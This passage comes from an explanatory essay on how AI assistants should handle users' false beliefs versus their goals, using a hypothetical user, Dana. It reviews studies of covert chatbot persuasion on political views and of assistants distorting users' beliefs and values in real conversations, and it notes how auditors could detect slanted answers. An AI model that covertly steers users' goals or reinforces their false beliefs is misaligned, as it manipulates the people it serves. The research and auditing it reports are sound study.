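These results are reassuring for the means-end rule, but less so than they seem. For many voters, supporting a candidate is closer to a choice of means than an end in itself, so we might expect their support to change with their beliefs. Perhaps it didn't change here because few people's support for Trump depended on their beliefs about unemployment in Ohio.

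*When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) supports this explanation. The researchers used a language model to ask people about their strongly held political attitudes and the belief they saw as central to one of them. Each participant then read a factual argument against that belief, an argument against another relevant belief, or a placebo. Both arguments weakened the beliefs they targeted, but the argument against the central belief changed the attitude more, and for longer. We would expect this if people partly based their attitudes on these beliefs. Similarly, Dana would still want the course if she heard that the college had a poor cafeteria, but not if she heard about the jobs.

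### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

A conversation can have more effect than a single correction. PsyPost reports that Hause Lin's team used chatbot conversations of about six minutes to move Americans' support for presidential candidates by nearly four points out of a hundred. Those chatbots were trying to persuade people, which an assistant following the means-end rule would not do, but the experiment gives some idea of how much an assistant could change people's preferences if it broke the rule.

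In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether an assistant could do this secretly. They built a chatbot, had people use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, each person in one of these two groups also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

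| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in attitude, on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for paying $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median words per conversation in sentences naming basic income | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in how far people thought the chatbot was trying to persuade them, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

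The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never encountered the hidden argument, even though the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested topics to the platform to create more openings. But lack of exposure can't fully explain the weak result. The estimated effect on people who did encounter the argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations, and those whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings were no more persuaded than the rest. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained discussion.

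The comparison may make the open conversation look slightly more effective than it is, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. In a side experiment, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot, which spoke favorably of it to some of them. The effect was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later.

The results also don't show whether people moved because their ends changed or because their beliefs about means did. One person may support a basic income because she thinks it would reduce poverty, which is a forecast, and another because she thinks everyone should have enough to live on, whatever the effects. The survey asked about the policy and about a guarantee of enough income to live on, but the researchers combined the answers into one index, which shows only how far people moved.

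A company that tried to turn Dana into a baker by dropping remarks into unrelated conversations would probably struggle. Users in the experiment slightly noticed even the restrained version, and became less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it. But Dana is asking her assistant about her career, so it has many chances to bring up baking, and a long discussion is natural. In that respect her situation is closer to the open conversation, except that she doesn't expect the assistant to take a side.

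Discussion may also weaken people's convictions more easily than it strengthens them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments in which conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days. When the AI tried to strengthen people's views, the researchers found no evidence that it succeeded. Nobody has shown that ambitions behave like political views, but if they do, an assistant that keeps discussing Dana's ambition could weaken it even while trying to encourage her.

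### Telling everything, answering questions or keeping quiet

An assistant that knows more than Dana has roughly three options, and each affects her goals differently.

| What the assistant does | Her derived goals | Her ends |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her everything relevant | Lapse if they rested on false beliefs | May shift because of how much she hears, or how vividly |
| Answers only what she asks | Lapse only if she asks the right question | Change mainly through her own inquiries |
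| Acts on the facts without telling her | Stay as they are, so she still wants the course | Stay as they are, at least until she finds out |

The first option depends on what "relevant" means. For Brandt, information is relevant if having it in mind would affect what a person wants or does. By that definition, all thirty videos could be relevant. The means-end rule needs a narrower definition, where a fact is relevant if it bears on whether an action would get Dana what she already wants.

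An assistant that answers only her questions avoids giving her unwanted information but doesn't help her where she most needs it. She is confident that the certificate will get her a job, so she has no reason to ask whether it will.

If we took "leave her ends as they are" literally, the safest option would be to act without telling her, since she can't react to facts she never hears. But she would resent that option most, so something must be wrong with the literal reading.

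The assistant can usually combine the first two options. It can volunteer the fact that undermines her plan, once and plainly, and share the rest if she asks.

### What the rule should forbid

Suppose Dana asks what analysts do all day. The assistant predicts that an honest answer would reduce the value she puts on the job from $20,000 to $800. The portfolio would then be worth 0.5 × $800 − $500, or −$100, so she would abandon it, even though it is worth $9,500 judged by her present goals.

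If the rule forbade the assistant to change her goals, the assistant would have to avoid answering the question. An assistant that simply maximized V* using her present u would also avoid answering, because it would count her change of mind as a loss. In both cases, the assistant would be hiding what a job is like from someone who wants to do it, supposedly out of respect for her ambition. People revise their goals as they think about them, and the assistant should not prevent this.

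If the rule allowed both changing her goals and trying to change them, the assistant could send all thirty videos as long as they were accurate. The company that earns a commission on baking courses could then talk her out of data analysis using only true information.

It seems better to forbid only the attempt to change her goals. The assistant could then answer her question honestly but couldn't send the videos to discourage her. However, it is hard to establish what a machine is trying to do. An assistant trained to satisfy its users might learn to mention whatever facts make them easier to satisfy, even if nobody at the company planned it.

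A designer can avoid some of this difficulty by specifying how the assistant decides what to volunteer. The assistant should estimate how much a fact would improve Dana's choice if her goals stayed the same. If it expects the fact to change her goals, that should count neither for nor against mentioning it. By this measure, learning the course's true success rate is worth $9,500 to Dana, because it leads her to choose the portfolio over an option worth nothing. The thirtieth video is worth nothing because she already knows what is in it. When she asks a question, the assistant should answer it, even if it expects the answer to change her mind about the job.

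This test differs from a cap on how far an assistant may shift someone's preferences, one of the constraints in *Constructive Alignment*. A single honest answer might change Dana's ambition a great deal and still pass, while a long series of small pushes toward baking would fail. She can also waive the test. If she wants to lose her craving for prestige and asks for help with Brandt's method, the assistant is helping her reach her own goal.

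Outsiders could check some of this without knowing what the assistant intends. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says, so independent auditors could detect it by comparing its answers to the same prompts. For example, they could invent pairs of users who share the same goals and false beliefs, but only one of whom looks like a promising customer for a baking course. If the assistant told that user more about the tedium of data analysis, it would be choosing its facts for the wrong reason. A slant in the answers it gives to everyone would be harder to detect.

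## Telling a false belief from an unusual goal

To work out which fact would improve Dana's choice, an assistant has to know what she believes and what she wants. The examples so far have included both, but in practice an assistant often sees only a request or a choice. The same choice can come from a false belief about means or from an unusual goal, and the means-end rule is not much use to an assistant that can't tell which one led to the choice.

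### Two reasons for taking the same course

Suppose Dana asks to enroll in the course. She may want only the job and overestimate her chance of getting it. Or she may know the odds and also want the certificate for its own sake, because nobody in her family has ever had a qualification. If the certificate itself is worth $12,000 to her, the net value of the course is 0.2 × $20,000 + $12,000 − $4,000, or $12,000.

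| | Dana overrates the course | Dana wants the certificate itself |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a job she gives the course | 80% | 20% |
| Value of the certificate apart from the job | $0 | $12,000 |
| What the course seems worth to her | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| What the course is worth on the accurate chance | $0 | $12,000 |
| What the portfolio is worth on the accurate chance | $9,500 | $9,500 |
| What would serve her best | The portfolio | The course |

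She makes the same request in both cases and would pay the same for the course, but the right help is opposite.

Suppose the assistant must act without asking her. If she wants the certificate and it builds her a portfolio, she loses $2,500. If she is mistaken and it enrolls her, she loses $9,500. The portfolio therefore has the higher expected value whenever the chance that she is mistaken exceeds about 21%. An assistant that simply maximized expected value would overrule her even if it were 75% sure she was not mistaken, and it would regularly give people with unusual goals what more typical people want.

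Telling her the accurate figure and letting her choose avoids most of this. But the assistant can't mention every fact it has, and its choice of what to mention depends on a guess about what she already knows. An assistant that works alone for hours also settles many small questions without asking her.

### Probability times utility

The same difficulty arises beyond certificates. A person's choice shows how much she values an option overall, which depends on both how likely she thinks a result is and how much she wants it. One person may give a 50% chance to a result worth 8 to her, and another may give an 80% chance to a result worth 5 to her. Multiplying chance by worth, both value the option at 4, since 0.5 × 8 = 0.8 × 5. If the accurate chance is 50%, the option is worth 4 to the first person but only 2.5 to the second. Someone who knows only what each would pay for the option can't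 tell which of them needs correcting.

More choices can help if they are the right kind. An assistant could offer Dana a choice between a bet that pays $100 if a typical graduate of the course finds a job within a year and one that pays $100 if she draws a red ball from a bag. Her fondness for certificates affects neither bet. If she finds the bets equally attractive when 80% of the balls are red, she thinks that 80% of graduates find jobs within a year. This method would be impractical for careers advice because few people would tolerate it, but it does separate what she believes from what she wants.

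The statistician Leonard Savage proved a general theorem of this kind, which Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) discuss in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. If a person's choices satisfy Savage's conditions, we can represent them as a weighted average of her "taste" for the possible outcomes, with her beliefs as the weights. One of these conditions, *state independence*, is that how much she wants an outcome doesn't depend on the state of the world.

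This condition fails easily. Suppose the bet is on whether Dana herself gets a job. She correctly thinks her chance is 50%, and $100 would be worth twice as much to her if she were out of work. If we count $100 as worth 1 when she has a job, the bet on her job is worth 0.5 × 1, or 0.5. If a share r of the balls are red, the bet on the bag is worth r × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2), or 1.5r. The bets are equally attractive when r is one third, so the assistant would conclude that she puts her chance at 33% and wrongly tell her that she was too pessimistic.

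Benavoli and colleagues don't assume state independence. In their approach, a machine learns the combined value of each option directly from a person's choices, without separating her beliefs from her tastes. This is enough to predict what she will choose. But the machine would learn that the course is worth $12,000 to Dana whichever column of the table she belongs in, so it couldn't apply the means-end rule.

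They ask when a robot will let a person overrule it. They prove that if she sometimes chooses wrongly, the robot will reliably let her overrule it only if it takes account of its own uncertainty about what she wants. They also show that a person will look irrational if she has to choose between options she can't compare, because she may choose differently from one day to the next. An assistant could easily mistake this inconsistency for an error.

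Separating beliefs from desires may require observing a great many choices, even when it is possible in principle. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, simulated decision makers whose beliefs and utilities were known, and tried to recover both from their choices. The choices gave a precise estimate of how reliably each decision maker picked the option that was best by its own standards, but very little information about its beliefs or utilities separately, because a stronger belief could make up for a weaker desire.

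Helzner included gambles with stated odds, which leave only the utilities to estimate, while keeping the total number of choices the same. This shrank the range of uncertainty about the utilities by less than 1%. These gambles weren't designed to be as informative as possible, so better ones might do more. Still, an assistant that only watches Dana shop may need a very long time to tell a false belief from an unusual goal.

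### Landing a spacecraft by someone else's physics

One way around the problem is to begin with tasks where everybody knows the goal. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, used this idea to help people control machines they misunderstood. Their method has four steps:

1. The program watches a person attempt several tasks whose goals it already knows.
2. It assumes that her actions are close to the best ones given her own beliefs about how the machine works, and it looks for the beliefs that would make her actions most likely.
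3. When she starts a task with an unknown goal, the program uses those beliefs to work out what she expects each action to do.
4. It then takes whatever action will really have that effect.

Suppose a woman is steering a dot across a grid and thinks a certain key moves it left, when the key really moves it down. A program that is given her targets can infer this belief from a few of her misses. When she later presses the key on the way to a target the program hasn't been given, the program moves the dot left.

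The second step uses a formula very like the one for the value of an action in the means-end rule. In simplified form, the value that the user sees in an action a is

Q(a) = Σ T(s | a) × W(s)

where T(s | a) is the chance she gives to ending up in state s, and W(s) is how good that state is for the task, including what she can do from there. The method assumes that she picks each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power Q(a), so that she usually takes the action that looks best to her but sometimes slips. On the practice tasks, the program knows what the user is trying to achieve. It can therefore attribute her odd actions to T, her beliefs.

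The program needs to watch the woman practice with several targets, so that it has to find one set of beliefs that explains all her attempts. If it had watched her aim at only one target, it could explain everything she did by supposing that she thinks every key leads there.

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires three engines to land a spacecraft between two flags, which could be in any of nine places. Each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without. Without help, they tended to play as though gravity were weaker than it was, and often crashed. The program inferred that they were playing as though in a slower version of the game, where their actions would have made more sense.

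With help, the players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often. Both differences were statistically significant (F(1,11) = 109.58 for landings and 126.33 for crashes, p < 0.0001 for each). Players also rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| "My actions were carried out" | 4.83 | 5.50 |
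| "My intended actions were carried out" | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" | 4.58 | 6.00 |

The program overrode the players' key presses, yet they felt that it did more of what they meant. This is a good example of silent correction that people seem to welcome, like handing Fred the box with the diamond in it. The rise in the last row is a little troubling. Players became more confident that they understood the game, but the help hadn't taught them the real physics. It had made the spacecraft behave more as if their mistaken physics were true.

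Dana's assistant could use a similar method by watching her advise a friend who only wants a job. If Dana recommends the course, she probably overrates it. If she recommends a portfolio but takes the course herself, she probably wants something from it besides a job, unless she thinks her friend's situation is different.

But an assistant won't often have such convenient evidence. Reddy and colleagues say that their method could in principle learn from tasks with unknown goals, but that this usually makes the right beliefs too hard to find. In one of their simulations, a version of an older method that tried to learn goals and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than theirs. The players in the study also shared roughly the same mistake, so the program could help each new player with beliefs it had learned from earlier players, whereas Dana's reasons for wanting a certificate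 may be entirely her own.

### Donuts, a closed noodle shop and a misspelled pear

A person who seems to have an unusual goal may instead hold a false belief, give in to temptation, plan badly or press the wrong button. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that accounts for a person's wants, false beliefs and present bias together.

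In their main example, a woman sets off by the shortest path toward a vegetarian café. The path takes her past a donut shop, and she stops and eats there instead. Another branch of the donut shop was closer to where she started, so her route makes little sense if she wanted donuts all along. At least three explanations fit, and they call for different help under the means-end rule.

| Explanation | What the assistant might do |
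|---|---|
| She wanted the café but gave in when she smelled the donuts | Offer a route that avoids the donut shop, if she would like one |
| She wanted donuts and didn't know the nearer branch was open | Tell her about the nearer branch |
| She likes the farther branch better | Nothing |

The program starts with a large set of possible people, who differ in what they want, what they believe, how heavily they discount the future and whether they foresee their own temptations. It calculates how likely each would be to take the observed route and adjusts the probability of each accordingly. Several explanations usually remain plausible. For instance, if the walker takes a longer route to the café, past a closed noodle shop, she may have been avoiding the donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

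People's conclusions depend heavily on what else they know. In one experiment, Evans and colleagues told participants that the walker had accurate knowledge and showed them that she had gone to the café before. These participants favored explanations that involved temptation. Other participants, who wrote their own explanations for the same route without that background, more often mentioned false beliefs or a simple preference.

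A third experiment had three episodes, in which the walker ate donuts twice and went to the café once. A program that did not account for temptation inferred that she preferred donuts. The full program gave a 59% probability to her preferring the café, and 54% of 50 participants also thought she did. The margin of error was 7 points, so the true share may be below half. The walker was imaginary, so there was no right answer, and the researchers could only compare the program's guesses with people's. Someone who doubts that present bias is an error will also doubt the full program's conclusion.

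In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) chose each animated character's goal in advance, so there was a right answer when participants watched the characters and guessed their goals. The characters made three kinds of mistakes: they temporarily confused their goal with a similar one, planned only a few steps ahead, or carried out an action they hadn't intended.

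In one animation, a character wants a red gem behind two locked doors. It uses a key on the first door without collecting the other keys, which makes the gem permanently unreachable. Participants guessed the red gem as soon as the first door opened, even though they could see that the character would never reach it. A standard program, built on the assumption that people plan perfectly apart from random slips, treated the mistake as evidence of a different goal and shifted its guess toward the yellow gem, which the character could still get.

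In the other experiment, a character stacks lettered blocks to spell "pear" but produces "paer". Participants recognized the intended word, while the standard program favored words such as "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer" than "pear" does. Programs that allowed for such mistakes matched people's guesses more closely. In the gem experiment, the program that allowed for mistaken plans and actions had a correlation of 0.87 with the guesses of 18 participants. In the word experiment, the program that also allowed for mistaken goals had a correlation of 0.86 with the guesses of 27 participants.

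Participants were better at guessing goals than at saying what had gone wrong. When asked afterward about the last animations they had seen, they noticed 81% of the mistakes with gems and 70% of those with words, and never reported a mistake where there was none. But they correctly identified mistaken actions only 20% of the time. This matters for the means-end rule because an assistant could infer Dana's goal correctly without knowing whether she needs a fact, a reminder or a better keyboard.

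The experiments also left out the hardest case, a person with an unusual goal. Alanqary and colleagues gave participants a list of five English words and told them that the character was spelling one of them, so "paer" could only be a mistake. Much of the participants' success came from knowing this in advance. Outside the laboratory, "paer" might be a surname or the name of a new company, and an observer who rearranged the blocks to help would get in the way.

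### When to fetch the apple

More recently, researchers have studied whether machines can use this kind of inference to help someone at the right moment. In *MindHelper*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave a robot two kinds of task in simulated homes. In one, a person has a false belief, for example about where something is. In the other, the robot must infer the person's goal, for example from how he searches the room.

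The robot is supposed to correct only some of the false beliefs it detects. If David wrongly thinks the apple is where he left it but isn't looking for it, the robot should do nothing. It should fetch the apple from the refrigerator only after his mistake has stopped him from finding it. The means-end rule similarly covers false beliefs that would make a person miss a goal, but the robot waits until the mistake has caused trouble, which could be too late when a $4,000 course fee is at stake.

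The models that Zhang and colleagues tested did badly. The table shows three of them beside MindClaw, the system that the researchers built themselves.

| System | Tasks completed | Helped in time when someone needed help | Stayed out of the way when nobody did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.80% | 10.59% | 99.51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.25% | 0% | 86.61% |
| OneThinker | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| MindClaw | 14.36% | 35.71% | 99.90% |

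The high scores in the last column mostly don't show that the models can judge when to stay silent. OneThinker, a model built for reasoning about video, stayed silent through every episode, including all those in which someone needed help. A test that counted only unwelcome interference would have given it a perfect score. Newer models may do better.

MindClaw keeps one table of where objects are (p* in the notation of the means-end rule) and another of where each person thinks the objects are (p). When the researchers removed these tables, the system completed no tasks. When they kept the tables but removed the learned guidelines about when to update them and when to act, it completed 3.06% of tasks. In 60.55% of the cases where that version should have recorded a new belief, it did nothing.

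These results suggest that an assistant needs an explicit record of what a person believes, and that keeping the record up to date is hard even when the beliefs are about something as simple as apples. They don't show that a machine can tell a false belief from an unusual goal. Zhang and colleagues sorted the scenes into the two kinds beforehand and graded the robot on how well it helped, not on whether it diagnosed the scene correctly. If David were opening cupboards because he enjoys looking through them, a robot that handed him an apple would have misread him, but the benchmark doesn't include a case like this.

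### Any goal can explain any behavior

All of these methods assume something about how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without some such assumption the task is impossible. They describe a person as a goal together with a *planner*, which is whatever turns her goal into behavior, including all her biases and mistakes:

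planner(goal) = behavior

An observer sees only the behavior. For any behavior and any goal, there is a planner that produces that behavior when given that goal, because a planner can produce the same behavior whatever its goal.

Watching for longer doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. They also apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about an assistant that doesn't know which goal is right. Whatever the assistant does, there is some goal under which its loss is at least half the worst it could have caused.

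Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation leads to the wrong ones. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given goal and planner. The table applies their explanations to Dana.

| What Dana wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To be an analyst | Fairly sensibly, but she overrates courses |
| Nothing | She does what she does whatever she wants |
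| At every moment, to do exactly what she is doing | Perfectly, one step at a time |
| At every moment, to avoid what she is doing | She always picks what she wants least |
| Not to be an analyst | She reverses every sensible plan |

All five rows predict the same behavior. The three in the middle are about as simple as any explanation can be, because a program for each one needs little more than a description of what Dana does. The last row is about as simple as the first, since it only negates both the goal and the planner. An assistant that chose by simplicity alone would have no reason to think that Dana wants to be an analyst rather than dreads it.

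*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) makes the same point in terms of information. A person's goal and her way of planning together contain more information than her behavior does, so an observer can't work out both from her behavior alone. But the paper assumes that an observer who also knew exactly how her planning goes wrong could deduce what she wants.

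The theorem only rules out learning what people want from behavior and simplicity alone, which nobody does in daily life. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share what the paper calls "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable planning. A machine could start from some of these. The paper's argument that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones is also informal, and Armstrong and Mindermann call the claim a conjecture. They base it on how intricate human biases are and on the failure of past attempts to find a simple theory of them. The problem of the minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

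The means-end rule already includes one assumption of this kind, that a person mostly chooses what looks best to her given her own beliefs. That assumption rules out the possibility that Dana reverses her plans. But it doesn't settle whether she overrates the course or wants the certificate, because in either case her choice is sensible given her own beliefs and goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking inside the person. In their example, a poker player with a strong hand calls her opponent's bet. She may want to win his money and think from her cards that she will. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations. If she were a computer program, we could check whether she calculated the odds from the cards or from his behavior, as long as the program's parts did what their labels suggested.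 Nobody can yet read a human brain this way, so with Dana the obvious alternative is to ask.

### What asking adds

Dana's answer to a question is also behavior, so the theorem applies to her words as well as her choices. Whatever her goal is, some planner would make her say "I only want the job." Asking helps only if we assume that people usually mean what they say and have some idea of what they think. That is also a normative assumption, but a modest one, and it is hard to see how anyone could help another person without it.

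Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to be cautious about a person's own account of her rationality. People's reports of their values can change with the order of the questions. In Slovic and Tversky's study of the Allais paradox, some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing an argument. People also don't notice some of their own biases. So if an assistant asks Dana whether she is being irrational, it would be unwise to take her answer as final.

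Asking for her forecast is much safer. If the assistant asks how likely the course is to get her a job, the Dana who overrates the course will say about 80% and the Dana who wants the certificate will say about 20%. The order of the questions might move either answer a little, but probably not by 60 percentage points.

Words and actions can also each supply information the other lacks. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that uses both. In one puzzle, a person asks for "the red key" when there are several. The assistant considers each goal she might have, works out how she would plan to reach it, and uses a language model to judge how likely she would be to say those words if that were her plan. It combines this with where she has been walking, and picks the key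 that fits both her words and her movements.

This assistant was more accurate and more helpful than GPT-4V or a system that followed instructions literally, and its guesses were close to those of human raters. But it treats the person as an approximately rational planner and has no separate record of her false beliefs. It can infer which key she means, but it isn't designed to detect that she is wrong about which door the key opens.

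Questions about goals are harder to answer than questions about chances. Dana may be embarrassed to admit that she wants something to hang on the wall, so she says she is taking the course for the job, which sounds more sensible. The assistant tells her that the chance of that is only 20%, and she asks to enroll anyway. If the assistant took her explanation literally, it would conclude that she hadn't understood and would probably explain the figures again.

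The assistant should ask her once more what she thinks the chance is. If she still says 80%, she doesn't believe the figure, and the assistant can show her the records behind it. If she now says 20%, she has no false belief about the odds left to correct. She probably has a reason she hasn't mentioned, and the assistant should enroll her without making her explain it.

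## What current AI assistants are told to do and what they do

How an assistant would treat Dana depends largely on the company that trained it. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document on how its models should behave. Neither document names the means-end rule, but both include instructions for cases like hers.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the values and behavior the company wants from its assistant, Claude. Anthropic uses the document in training and calls it the "final authority" on its vision for Claude.

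Claude's constitution makes helping people on their own terms a very strong default. Claude should read instructions neither too literally nor too loosely, and pay attention to the goal behind them. It should volunteer relevant information unless something outweighs this, such as a danger to other people. When a plan looks mistaken, it should point out the problem and then respect the person's decision, as a good professional does with a client.

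For Dana, this means Claude should mention the 20% figure even though she asked only to enroll, then enroll her if she still wants the course. It shouldn't build the portfolio instead, because the constitution tells Claude not to substitute a different task for the one requested. This matches the most modest reading of the means-end rule.

However, under the constitution, Claude should also care about people's long-term well-being. Suppose Dana mentions that she has slept four hours a night for a month to fit in her job applications. If she knows what this is doing to her and accepts it, the means-end rule gives the assistant nothing to correct, but Claude still has a reason to say something. Claude is limited in how it may act on that concern, because the constitution treats moralizing and paternalism as disrespectful. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only herself,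 Claude should generally favor her autonomy.

The constitution says that whether it is fine for a person to rely on Claude for a task depends partly on whether she would endorse this on reflection. Some people who ask for code want to learn programming, and others don't. If Dana asks Claude to write all the analyses for her portfolio, Claude should consider whether she wants to learn to do them herself. This is partly a question about means, because she will do badly in an interview if she can't explain her own portfolio. But if she also wants to be good at statistics for its own sake, she may have two goals that conflict this evening and no false belief about either.

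### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI published the newest version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The new version's five main headings are faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, support for human agency, and care. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the news site 日本時事新聞, compares them with the old ones.

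The most relevant passage in OpenAI's Model Spec warns against two kinds of model. One follows instructions only literally, or seeks immediate approval, and so fails people in situations they didn't foresee. The other "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and substitutes its own judgment for theirs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the compromise that follows. The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, to consequences she has overlooked, or to a chance to think more carefully. It may raise these things with her, but it should not treat its prediction of her eventual decision "as a decision the user has already made".

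This rules out acting on behalf of an idealized Dana without consulting the real one. Read strictly, it would even require the assistant to tell Fred which box holds the diamond before handing it over, though that would delay him only a moment.

The means-end rule covers information and overlooked consequences, but not the chance to think more carefully. One of the Spec's examples is a user who might regret sending an angry email. If he thinks the email will make his boss apologize, he probably has a false means-end belief. If he knows it will end a friendship and wants to send it anyway, he has made no factual mistake, but GPT may still suggest that he wait. The Spec also mentions people who recognize that a harder choice serves their "deeper commitments", which is close to Engelen's view that we can use a person's deeper goals to judge her passing ones.

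Another example resembles Dana's postponed portfolio. A user who once asked GPT not to let him order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Spec counts ordering the cake straight away as a violation, because that ignores his earlier request. A flat refusal is also a violation, because it takes the earlier request too far. GPT should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether he would like to wait before deciding. He has no false belief about cake, so the means-end rule alone would have the assistant order it. The question is justified because he asked for help with impulse orders.

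If a user has said she wants to learn a skill and then asks GPT to do the work for her, the Spec says GPT should briefly explain the trade-off and let her choose between handing the task over and doing it together. It also says GPT must not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The lava cake example seems to have this problem. Asking once is clearly sensible, but the example doesn't show what GPT should do if the user says "deliberate exception" every night for a month.

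The Spec also tells GPT to keep what a user said separate from what GPT has guessed about her. This would help with nested goals, where an assistant often has to guess a person's further reasons.

### How far each document follows the rule

| | Means-end rule | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mistake about the facts | Correct it | Point it out, and volunteer relevant information by default | Raise relevant information and overlooked consequences |
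| The goal behind a request | Follow the person's own reasons | Attend to it without reading too much into the request | Work out what the person is trying to achieve |
| A choice the assistant disagrees with | Accept it once she knows the facts | State the concern, then respect her decision | Warn her, then leave the decision to her |
| What she would want on reflection | Matters only where a false belief about means is involved | Matters when she relies on Claude, as does her long-term well-being | A reason to check with her, but not to decide for her |

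Both documents let an assistant bring up more than the means-end rule does. Anthropic's adds well-being, and OpenAI's adds the chance to reconsider. Both still mostly limit the assistant to informing and advising, and neither would let it quietly replace Dana's ambition with a better one.

Both assistants can also correct less than the rule requires, because businesses that build on them often give them instructions too. Suppose the college that sells the certificate uses Claude or GPT to run its enrollment desk. Anthropic lets businesses restrict what Claude discusses, though they may not use it against the people it serves. OpenAI ranks a developer's instructions above a user's. The college could probably limit its assistant to dates and fees, in which case it would never tell Dana the 20% figure. Neither company would allow the assistant to tell her that the figure was 80%.

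OpenAI's reasons for restraint partly resemble the argument from authority over ends. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) appeals to human autonomy to explain why models should follow instructions and not their own view of what is good. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI had similarly said it wanted models to help users make their own best decisions without steering them.

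Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how the companies want their models to behave. Anthropic says that Claude might not always live up to its constitution, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Correcting facts and leaving values alone

An assistant could correct Dana's facts well and still push her toward other goals. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measures how well assistants support people's control over their own lives, scoring six behaviors separately. One is correcting a false claim in a simulated user's question, and another is not trying to change the values the user expresses. The other four are asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and keeping social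 boundaries. Language models wrote the questions and graded the answers.

Support for users was low to moderate overall and varied considerably by developer and behavior. Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst at leaving users' values alone. So an assistant may do well on most measures of respect for users and still fail the one concerning their goals, which a developer would miss by looking only at the total score.

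The result doesn't show that correcting facts leads an assistant to meddle with values. The test also took place before Anthropic published its constitution. And the grader has to separate facts from values in each answer, which can be difficult. Suppose Dana says prestige matters more to her than anything else and asks for a list of prestigious employers. If the assistant adds that most of them expect staff to work weekends, the addition is true and perhaps useful, but it may also hint that she should care less about prestige.

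### Distorted beliefs and judgments in real conversations

Tests with simulated users can't show how often such things happen in practice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to look for *disempowerment* in about 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. They distinguished three forms, which the table applies to Dana.

| What the conversation might distort | How it could happen to Dana | Conversations with severe potential for it |
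|---|---|---|
| Her beliefs about the world | The assistant agrees that the course almost guarantees a job | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Her value judgments | It tells her that a serious person puts career before family, and she starts judging her life that way | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Her actions | It writes a resignation letter that she sends unchanged, though it doesn't reflect what she cares about | About 1 in 6,000 |

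The first row covers failures to correct a belief, or worse, and the second covers the kind of interference with a person's goals that the means-end rule forbids. Severe potential for the first was about 1.6 times as common as for the second. Both are rare, but at the rate in the second row, a service that handled ten million conversations a day would have nearly 5,000 with severe potential for such interference. The figures describe conversations that could lead to harm, and the researchers usually couldn't see what people did afterward.

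People often invited this by asking Claude what they should do or whether they were in the wrong, and they accepted the answer with little resistance. They also rated conversations with the potential for disempowerment higher than other conversations. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that a person had acted on a distorted value judgment or done something inconsistent with her values. Some of these users said they regretted a message Claude had written for them. But people who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated the conversations favorably.

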